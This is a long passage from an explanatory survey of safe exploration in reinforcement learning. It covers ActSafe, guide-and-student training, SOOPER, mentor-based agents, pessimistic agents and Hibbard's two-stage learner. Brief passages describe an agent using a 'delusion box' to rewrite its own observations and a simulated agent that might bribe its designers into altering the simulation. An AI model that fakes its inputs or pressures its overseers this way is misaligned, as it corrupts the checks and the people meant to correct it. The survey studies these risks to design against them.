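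*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes the same limitation in its own method. Its guarantee covers only policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. More accurate learning may open a route by allowing a smaller safety margin, which can connect sets of safe policies that a larger margin separates. A model that generalises well might also certify the right-hand route from what it has learned on the left, but neither theorem guarantees this.

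SWEET can get around such gaps because its agent can run a rejected policy in a small share of episodes and a harmless one in the rest. The policies in ActSafe's theory choose one definite action in each state, so they do not allow this kind of mixing. The robot's owner may prefer this restriction, but it becomes a problem if the morning's job requires the right-hand route.

### The theorem and what it assumes

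The main theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. First, every policy that the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. Second, the agent can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that it could reach in $m$ expansions, once the number of episodes $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{I_n\,\beta_n^4}\ge\frac{C\,(m+1)\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

$I_n$ is the maximum information gain, the most the data could reveal about the dynamics, and $C$ collects constants such as the size of the noise. The set of reachable policies also shrinks slightly as $\varepsilon$ grows, because the agent must allow for its remaining error.

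The first phase does not use the reward, and the proof requires only that the reward be bounded. The same data would therefore work for any bounded reward the robot might receive in the morning, provided that a reachable policy is good enough for the job. However, the right-hand side grows as $H^6$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. Doubling $H$ multiplies it by 64, and for the 1,000-step episodes in the team's larger experiments, $H^6$ is $10^{18}$. The theorem shows that exploration eventually ends, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real robot would need.

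The inequality has a solution only if the information gain grows slowly as data accumulate. Vignola and colleagues explicitly assume this and note that it holds for several common models of smooth functions.

Smoothness also matters for safety. The agent needs to know $L_c$ and $L_f$, and the dynamics must be regular enough for a Gaussian process to learn them with a known error bound. A rolling trolley fits this description well, but a cabinet does not if a slight difference in force decides whether it topples. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision does not fit either, although the ActSafe paper uses such a cost in one of its experiments.

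The proof depends mainly on calibration. If the error bars are too narrow, the set of plausible models may leave out the true one, and the agent will then certify dangerous policies without any warning. As in SWEET, the limit applies to expected cost, so a single run can exceed it even with perfect calibration.

### From the theory to simulated robots

The team tested the Gaussian-process version on two standard control problems. In the first, a motor at the pivot swings a pendulum, which must not turn too fast. In the second, a cart balances a pole and must stay near the centre of its track. The agent explored for ten episodes without a reward and was then given the task of swinging the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe stayed within the safety limits while it explored. A variant that used only the model's best guess and ignored the error bars broke them, as did OPAX, an earlier method that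 explores without regard to safety. Both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so for robots that see through a camera, the team replaced them with an ensemble of neural networks and used the disagreement between the networks as the measure of uncertainty. This practical version departs from the theory in several ways:

- Finding the worst plausible model is intractable. The agent instead adds $\lambda$ times the disagreement to the predicted cost, and the researchers tune $\lambda$ by hand.
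- The agent does not keep a list of permitted policies. It searches among all policies and uses the estimated worst-case cost as a constraint.
- The search method keeps every intermediate policy within the limit only if its estimates have no systematic error, which the team could not ensure.
- Untrained networks make poor predictions, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps during which nobody penalises unsafe behaviour.

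The last of these changes matters most for the robot's night in the building. The warm-up is less than 5% of the training data, but its 200 episodes of 1,000 steps give the robot enough time to break a cabinet. The team suggests collecting these data under supervision or in a simulator. In one experiment, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in a simulator and then moved to a version with different motor gearing and floor friction. Without the pessimistic costs and the cautious search method, the move was not always safe.

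The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and limited the safety cost to 25 per episode. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke this limit far less than three other methods (LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO) on every task, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward. Further tests used sparse rewards, which gave the agent little guidance until it was close to its goal. In these, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued the reward from the start, and broke the limit once, in one of the three tasks.

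Exploring cautiously sometimes sped up learning. In a version of the cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough in a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it could also explore dangerous states and so had more to learn. ActSafe has this advantage only when the later task lies within the safe region, as it did here.

Because of the approximations, the theorem doesn't fully cover what the robots run. Vignola and colleagues narrow this gap by drawing a finite number of complete models from the Gaussian process and requiring a policy to be safe, with some margin, under each of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the truth, so their safety theorem applies to a rule that a computer can check. But the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and their experiments with Gaussian processes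 used 30 samples. They also tested a neural-network version, which the theorem doesn't cover, on a remote-controlled race car, and it stayed within its cost limit over 75 episodes.

### Training a guide where accidents are tolerated

ActSafe's warm-up is effectively a short stay in a laboratory. Yang and colleagues do all of their agent's reward-free training in a laboratory and call the resulting safe policy the guide. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the real environment under the guide's protection.

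Yang and colleagues encourage the guide to explore by rewarding it for the distance it covers in each step and for keeping its actions varied. A guide rewarded only for variety acted at random within the limit and stayed in a small area. It still protected the student, but the student needed more practice to do well.

The student starts each episode in control. At the first sign of a cost, the guide takes over until the end of the episode. The student also receives a modified reward,

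$$r_t+w\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which penalises actions that the guide would rarely take. An action to which the guide gives a probability of 0.5 loses $0.69w$, while one with a probability of 0.01 loses $4.6w$. The weight $w$ rises when the student is unsafe and falls as it becomes safe, so the student imitates the guide at first and later follows the task.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three Safety Gym tasks, the hardest of which had eight hazards and a vase in new positions every episode. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early in training, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Starting from a pre-trained safe policy did not help, because the policy adapted badly to the new reward. Only the guide with its takeover rule and another method, EGPO, stayed within the limit throughout training. EGPO relied on an expert that had already trained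 on the real task, and the policy it produced was unsafe without the expert. When Yang and colleagues replaced the takeover rule with a fixed schedule for handing control to the student, the guide and student together were not reliably safe.

They also prove that the guide has the same expected cost in the real environment as in the laboratory, if the information it uses captures everything that affects safety. The proof covers the guide acting alone, not the takeover rule, which responds only after a cost has occurred. That works in Safety Gym, where an episode may include several small costs, but the robot's guide would take over only after the student had broken the cabinet. The evaluation also leaves out accidents in the laboratory, although one guide can serve many students.

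Unlike the guide, ActSafe can learn on site about a danger that wasn't present in the laboratory, provided that its starting policies are safe on site and its model is calibrated.

### Handing over before the limit

SOOPER, a method that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, also switches to a trusted policy, but it does so when the forecast cost reaches the limit, before any breach. It extends the line of work that includes ActSafe by adding a way to learn from these interventions.

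The agent plans in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline policy would take over. At that point the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the baseline would still earn. If that estimate is 40 points, a plan that triggers the baseline gets 40 points from there, so the agent looks for plans that earn more without triggering it. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, its forecasts become less pessimistic and the baseline takes over less often.

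Wendl and colleagues object to ActSafe's separate exploration phase because the agent may perform arbitrarily badly during it and spends effort on behaviour unrelated to its task. They prove that the average performance gap per episode between their own agent, SOOPER, and the best safe policy tends to zero. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER was the only method that always stayed within the safety limit, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that was safe on the same task. On a real race car that had to drive around tyres, it earned about twice the reward of its baseline and stayed within the limit throughout.

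The objection applies when the task already exists. A robot that has not yet been given a task has no task performance to lose, and without a reward there is no way to tell which behaviour is irrelevant. ActSafe's exploration could still, in principle, run under the takeover rule, because Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem does not depend on the exploring policy's objective.

However, the baseline has to be very good at avoiding harm. Its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy from any state, including states it would never enter by itself. A robot that stays parked meets this condition in an empty corridor, but perhaps not halfway down a ramp.

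### Cheaper estimates of safety

With the standard method, the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. CoLSAFE-MDP, from *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), avoids this cubic growth for a simpler problem than ActSafe's, in which the environment is a finite grid and only the safety and reward of each cell are unknown. But the limit is stricter, because it applies to every cell the agent enters rather than to an average over an episode.

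The algorithm estimates the safety of a cell from a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$. It keeps running totals for each cell, so a new measurement changes only a few numbers nearby, however much data the agent already has. The error bound for a cell is

$$L\lambda+\text{a noise term},$$

where $L$ is the most that safety or reward can change per unit of distance. The noise term shrinks with more measurements, but $L\lambda$ does not, because the average always includes neighbouring cells that may differ.

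The agent keeps one map of cells it treats as safe and another of cells that might still prove safe. A cell is on the first map if it is safe even by the lowest estimate in its error range, and if the agent can both reach and leave it through other safe cells. The agent travels only within the first map, and goes to the most uncertain cell there that borders the second map. When its uncertainty is low enough everywhere on the first map, it starts to pursue the reward. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe cell.

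The guarantee on the final reward is looser. In the experiments, $L\lambda$ was 0.08 and the discount factor was 0.99. If the reward per step is at most 1, the theorem allows a shortfall of at least 16 points out of a possible 100. On random grids, however, the algorithm did about as well as SNO-MDP, an older method based on Gaussian processes.

The researchers also ran both methods on a map of Martian terrain, where steep slopes were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP needed 0.79 seconds of computation to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. It entered no unsafe cells, while SNO-MDP entered one. The paper reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe and SNO-MDP certified 674. This comparison is hard to interpret because the map has only 1,600 cells (40 by 40), so the first figure cannot be a count of cells.

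The simpler estimator uses less computation, but it needs more measurements because it extends the safe area more cautiously. This tradeoff is reasonable for a rover with a weak processor but poor for a machine that is slow or expensive to move.

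## Curiosity where mistakes cannot be undone

SWEET's agent starts afresh after every episode, and ActSafe's agent needs dynamics that change smoothly. A real building may not meet either condition. The theory of general reinforcement learning assumes neither. Its agents are never reset, and their environment may follow any rule a computer program can simulate, including rules that change over time or depend on everything the agent has done. Some of these environments, which are called computable, contain traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about rewards, an agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

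### Knowledge-seeking agents

Two of the agents that the theorem covers borrow their exploration method from an agent that has no reward. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world optimally, with no teacher. The full version weighs every environment that a program can simulate, which no computer can do, so the robot in the unfamiliar building could only run a simplified version with a limited list of candidate environments.

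A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of candidate environments and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities after every observation and follows the plan with the highest expected information gain about which candidate is true. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) developed this approach for environments that involve chance in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. An earlier version sought observations with high entropy instead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts that version, much as a screen of static distracts an agent that seeks surprise.

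Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take. By contrast, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a Bayesian agent that maximises reward eventually learns what its own behaviour earns, but if it wrongly expects little reward from the left-hand corridor, it may never go there and find out.

Knowledge-seekers also have less reason to deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-maximising agent would use the box to always observe the highest reward, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would use it to make them trivially predictable. A knowledge-seeker learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself, so Ring and Orseau argue, without a full proof,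 that such an agent would not keep using the box.

Such an agent can expect to learn no more than the entropy of its initial beliefs. An infinite list of candidates with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of only 2 bits. An agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy therefore runs out of things worth exploring, and designers can use this to decide when it should explore and when it should pursue reward.

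BayesExp uses a threshold to decide when to explore. When the best available plan is expected to yield more information than the threshold, the agent follows that plan for a stretch of time. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward and checks again. Over the agent's life, the threshold falls towards zero and the stretches get longer. Each stretch lasts until the steps after it carry only a small share of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 1%, each stretch lasts 459 steps.

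Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, decides by chance. In Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, the agent considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At any step, it continues an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps earlier with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

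where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that the expedition promised at its start and $\eta$ is a constant. Inq makes this decision anew at every step. For a ten-step expedition the probability is at most 1 in 1,100 each time, so the chance of completing one in this way is below 1 in $10^{30}$. Over an infinite life, even that is enough for the proof. In grid worlds of 20 by 20 cells, where a practical approximation used short plans, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly picks one candidate environment at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were the true one.

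### Choosing a standard that traps allow

Trial and error works when an agent can use the result of one trial in the next. Suppose the robot again faces two doors without knowing which is which, but now both lock behind it. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point per step forever, the other to a room where it earns nothing. The robot learns which door is which by going through one, but by then it can't switch. As with the stairwell, no rule for choosing works in both possible buildings, and in at least one of them the expected loss is at least half a point per step for the rest of the robot's life.

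No agent can therefore guarantee that its average loss, compared with following the best policy from the start, will shrink to zero in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also rejects several other standards. One is Pareto optimality, which an agent satisfies if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard if the environments include all computable ones. Another is maximising expected reward under the agent's initial beliefs, but bad initial beliefs can make the agent perform arbitrarily badly.

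What remains is asymptotic optimality. Let $V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the average discounted reward, between 0 and 1, that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could reach from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

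The weak form only requires the average of this gap over time to go to zero. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are weakly optimal, and Inq is strongly optimal if it does not keep becoming more far-sighted.

The standard is lenient because the comparison starts from wherever the agent is now. A robot stuck in the worthless room is behaving optimally, because nothing it could do there would get it more reward. An agent that destroys itself at the first step also qualifies, as Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on Inq. The theorem about curiosity is striking because it shows that even this lenient standard is dangerous.

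### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption: in the true environment, the value of the agent's future never approaches 1. The agent may receive the highest reward at infinitely many individual steps, but it cannot settle into near-perfect rewards forever. The proof then shows that the agent can never stop trying anything that it keeps having the chance to try. In the robot's building, it runs as follows:

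1. Suppose the robot keeps returning to the room with the fragile cabinet, but pushes the cabinet only five times in its endless life.
2. Imagine a second building that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth push. After that push, every reward is the highest possible, forever. If a program can simulate the real building, a slightly longer program can simulate this one, so the robot's guarantee has to hold there too.
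3. The robot never makes a sixth push, so it has the same experiences in both buildings and acts the same way.
4. In the second building, one more push would always have been worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of pushes, so the robot pushes the cabinet infinitely often.
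6. If each push has at least a 0.1% chance of toppling the cabinet, the chance that it is still standing is at most 37% after 1,000 pushes and 0.0045% after 10,000. In the limit it is zero.

Steps 1 to 5 are an example of the paper's Try Everything Lemma, which also covers plans of any fixed length. If the robot carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, then infinitely often one more step might open heaven, so the same argument applies to the tenth step.

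The theorem applies to any event. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For a strongly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The constraint is slightly looser for a weakly optimal agent, because opportunities for an event that never happens may continue as long as they don't take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

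The theorem implies that the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing many others, just as mental hospitals have to take away pens to keep patients from harming themselves. This is an interpretation of the theorem, and they concede that it does not fit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

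In the cabinet example, the second outcome is good. If someone carries the cabinet out of the building before the robot arrives, the robot can try everything and the cabinet survives. Cohen and colleagues note that parents do something similar when they arrange a home where a child may break an arm but not a neck. This requires someone to know beforehand which things to remove.

### Agents that stop exploring

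The theorem can be read as a reason to drop the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough could fly. He never tested it, though he knew he might be missing something valuable.

AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date is still to come falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most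 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even if the date was step 101.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, and it's hard to disagree when a failed attempt could be fatal. However, the agent's safety then depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts out thinking that pushing cabinets is harmless and informative, it will push them. A comment in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* instead proposes comparing the agent only with the best strategy in a limited class that leaves out "just pick the absolute best answer", but does not work out which class that should be.

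### Before there is a reward

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about agents that maximise a reward, in the limit of infinite time, but the robot has one night and no reward. Applying the result to the robot is an inference that neither their paper nor the work on reward-free exploration proves.

The argument for the inference is that the proof needs only a small change. Suppose the robot must be ready for every reward in every computable building. If it never opens a door, its records are the same whether a toolbox is behind that door or another one. Tomorrow's job may be to fetch the toolbox, and a wrong choice may lock the robot in. It could be sure of choosing well only if it had already opened the doors. The owner's freedom to choose the reward replaces heaven in the proof, so the No Heaven assumption is no longer needed.

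In one night, though, the robot can't try everything even once, let alone infinitely often, and one locking door may cut it off from all the others. The time limit therefore makes full readiness impossible, rather than fatal as it is for an immortal agent. Designers can avoid the problem by accepting less than full readiness. SWEET's guarantee, for example, covers any reward, but only because the agent can start again after every episode and begins with a safe policy.

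A knowledge-seeker has some reason to be careful, because a trapped agent stops learning. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make a knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous". But if there is a finite amount to learn, this caution only postpones the danger, because the agent has less to lose as it learns more. Suppose a room holds 10 bits of information and there is a 10% chance that a robot that goes in won't get out. While 200 bits remain to be learned elsewhere, the expected loss from going in is 20 bits and the expected gain is about 9, so the robot stays out. Once only 50 bits remain elsewhere, the expected loss is 5 bits, and it goes in.

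The cabinet has even less protection, because breaking it barely reduces what the robot can learn later and may teach it something. An agent that values information avoids damage to its own ability to learn, which is quite different from the damage its owner cares about.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it has something to learn, it lets a mentor, such as a person or a trusted program, choose the next action. Otherwise, it picks the action that maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Mentee learns from the mentor's actions how the environment works and how the mentor tends to behave.

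The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on the expected information gain:

$$\beta=\sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. The fractions in front add up to 1. If $\eta$ is 0.1, Mentee defers 10% of the time when it expected one bit per step from every such period, and always defers when it expected ten bits per step.

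Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring falls to zero and the value of its policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates, and that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. The proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. If Mentee kept deferring at some steady rate, it would have to keep expecting to gain information, and over an infinite life the total would exceed that amount. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor would get. If its own plan would get less, it would change the plan.

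The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, but it must be trustworthy about the dangers. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They think letting the mentor veto the agent's actions is better if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up, but often it can't. A person may never think of some complicated and disastrous sequence of actions, and so never carry it out, yet still fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

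The experiment used 10 by 10 grids with walls. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step forever. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, and deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps.

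The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew every trap. It still shows that an agent can outperform a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps. But the guarantees cover only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

A mentor could also lead the robot through the building before it has a job. The robot would then learn what happens along the mentor's route. If the mentor never goes near the kitchen, the robot will know little about it in the morning. Mentee is guaranteed only to match what the mentor would have earned at the new job.

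### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that Mentee leaves open. Its agent ranks candidate world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$ (unrelated to Mentee's $\beta$). It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

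Suppose a robot has five models, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 8%, 4% and 3%, and $\beta$ is 95%. The first three add up to 93%, so the robot keeps four. A shortcut past the cabinet is worth 0.9 in every model except the fourth, where it is worth 0. The usual route is worth 0.5 in all of them. The shortcut has the higher average, 0.86, but its worst case is 0, so the robot takes the usual route.

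Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent has a mentor too. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance of deferring falls to zero.

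The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that is not too hard to compute, the probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true environment. The proof uses a hellish environment that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, no observation can tell the two apart, so the hellish environment's probability relative to the true one stays at a fixed ratio, called $c_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the hellish environment always stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The proof about curiosity also uses a world in which an untried action changes everything,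 but there the agent must be optimal in every environment, so it has to try the action in case it leads to heaven, whereas a pessimist avoids the action in case it leads to hell.

The designers never have to describe $E$. SWEET's agent would empty an aquarium repeatedly if its designers forgot to penalize doing so. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to empty it, even if no one had thought of aquariums.

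That protection takes a great deal of pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which leads the agent to assign a higher probability to the true environment. If that probability rose to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.9995 would be enough. The caution also applies to new things that are harmless or useful, because the agent cannot tell them from harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, since the calculation is manageable only for very simple sets of models.

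Even so, the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Without a reward, the robot could not use this method tonight, because the method defines the worst case in terms of reward. It could start in the morning, using the night's events as precedents. A mentor who wanted the robot to be useful would then have to demonstrate a wide range of things during the night.

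### Doing nothing as the safe option

A mentor may not be available, and supervising every robot soon becomes impractical when there are many. Liaw and Plaut ask what an agent can learn by itself if it can always choose to do nothing. In their "Heaven or Hell problem", an agent must guess blindly between an unboundedly good action and an unboundedly bad one. An agent that has the safe option and some knowledge of where the risky action works doesn't have to make this guess.

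In each round the agent sees a situation, described by $n$ numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing runs a policy from earlier training, whose reward is at most 1 but can be negative by any amount. The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from there. It sees the result of committing only when it commits.

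Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units away and $L$ is 1. Committing might always earn 1, or it might lose 999. No strategy does well in both cases, because an agent that never commits could miss 1,000 points and one that commits even once could lose 999.

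Their algorithm therefore draws a boundary around the familiar situation, at a distance of $\ln T$ for $T$ rounds. Beyond it, the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds the boundary is at about 13.8 units, so with $L=1$ no single trial can cost much more than 13 points, apart from noise. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected total loss is at most of order

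$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,p_T,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $p_T$ is the probability that a situation lies beyond the boundary.

The average loss per round thus falls to zero, but the formula guarantees little for realistic numbers of rounds. With two numbers per situation and the constants set to 1, the first term exceeds $T$ until $T$ is about $10^{20}$. The agent must also know $L$ and $\sigma$ in advance, but it doesn't need the known safety margin that SWEET requires.

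In the model, a catastrophe is a very large loss, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an agent can make up for any loss over enough rounds. But an agent in a trap can't get out, however many rounds follow. The algorithm also learns which situations are harmful by committing in them, provided the possible loss is not too large. If a broken cabinet counted as a loss of 10 points, the robot could break several before it learned to abstain.

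A robot that stays parked all night is abstaining, and in this model it learns nothing, because it gets information only by acting. A parked robot with a camera could still learn by watching its surroundings.

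## Learning without acting: Hibbard's two-stage agent and Scientist AI

A robot parked overnight with its camera on can learn about the room, but it can't break the cabinet or lock itself in. Some researchers want to build far more powerful systems this way, keeping the part that learns how the world works from ever acting in it. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (University of Wisconsin, 2012) proposed an early version that divides the work between two agents.

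A safe AI needs to know what people value, but people are bad at writing their values down. The AI would have to learn them from examples, much as translation programs improved once they learned from large samples of text instead of rules written by linguists. But learning something so complicated takes a powerful AI, which is unsafe until it has learned those values. To avoid this circular problem, Hibbard proposes building a powerful learner that takes no actions and an agent that acts only after the learner has finished.

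### The most probable program behind a record

The first-stage agent receives a history $h$, which is a record of actions and observations. It looks for the program $q$ that best explains the record:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,4^{-|q|}.$$

$P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. The factor $4^{-|q|}$ favours short programs. There are $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, so their probabilities add up to $2^{-n}$, and the total over all lengths is 1. If Hibbard had used 2 instead of 4, every length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite.

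In Hibbard's example, a program ignores the agent's actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the recorded observations are 1, 0, 1, then $P(h\mid q)=0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$.

A program that tosses a fair coin gives the same record a probability of 0.125. Each extra bit of length divides a program's score by four, so if the first program is just one bit longer, the fair-coin program scores higher. More data can reverse this ranking. After 100 observations, 80 of them ones, the first program scores higher even if it is 13 bits longer.

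The search always ends because only a finite number of programs need checking. A program that lists the recorded observations reproduces them with certainty, so if it is $n$ bits long, it scores $4^{-n}$, and any longer program scores lower. But there are too many programs to check in practice. If the listing program is 100 bits long, there are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ candidates, and a night of video would take far more than 100 bits. Hibbard leaves practical versions to later work.

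### From the report to a second agent

Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The agent's only action is to report a program, and it ranks programs only by the score above. The history is complete before the calculation begins, so no report can change any score. The agent also makes no predictions, including about what people will do with its report, even if the history contains enough information to make them.

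The proof is sound within the mathematical framework, and Hibbard concedes that it may look obvious. But it applies only to an exact search. A real system would have to approximate the search, perhaps with a neural network, and someone would have to show separately that training had not given the network aims of its own.

Designers then build the second agent, which acts. Its utility function, a score for possible futures that takes the place of a reward, comes from the models of individual people inside the reported program. The agent shows a simulated future to each simulated person, who rates it from 0 to 1. The ratings come from people as the agent currently models them, not as they would be in the simulated future, and people born in that future don't count. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by making people easier to please or by creating new people who are easy to please. Hibbard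 thinks the agent should still relearn its model and redefine its utility function periodically to keep up with changing values and new births, but warns that letting the utility function change could also carry risks.

Hibbard also gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. For example, if the agent averaged $\ln(1+x)$ instead of the rating $x$, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.087, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 0.054.

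Hibbard has no proof that the second agent is safe. He argues that it at least would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest rating. But the simulated people judge a future by looking at it rather than living in it, and real human values may not fit a utility function.

### Who acts, and who uses the report

The first-stage agent would learn little about what actions do from a record that contained none. Hibbard therefore has many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" act in its place and talk with every person while it watches. The surrogates are independent of the first-stage agent, so it can't act through them.

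The proposal assumes that its human-level agents are safe among people, but anyone who could build such agents would already have solved much of the original problem. It still helps by replacing the task of making a vastly powerful agent safe with that of making human-level agents safe. People could also do some of the acting themselves, as the mentor does for Mentee.

The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the report. It shows that the first-stage agent doesn't choose its report for the sake of its effects, but those effects may still be large, since an accurate model of every person would be valuable to an advertiser or an army. Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* suggests using the model as a simulator in which designers can test proposed agents. A simulated agent might then try to bribe the designers by offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the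 simulation in its favour.

Hibbard removes the motive by giving the simulated agent no utility after the simulation ends and by having nobody look at the results before it ends. He doesn't claim that this fully settles the matter. He considers the human users the greatest risk, because they may be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf.

### What watching leaves open

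Suppose the parked robot can see a freezer and a light in the kitchen. Both are on in 90% of its observations and off in the rest. The light may be an indicator that the freezer controls, or the switch for the light may also cut the power to the freezer.

| | Freezer controls light | Light switch controls freezer |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 90% | 90% |
| Both off | 10% | 10% |
| Freezer on after someone switches off the light | 90% | 0% |

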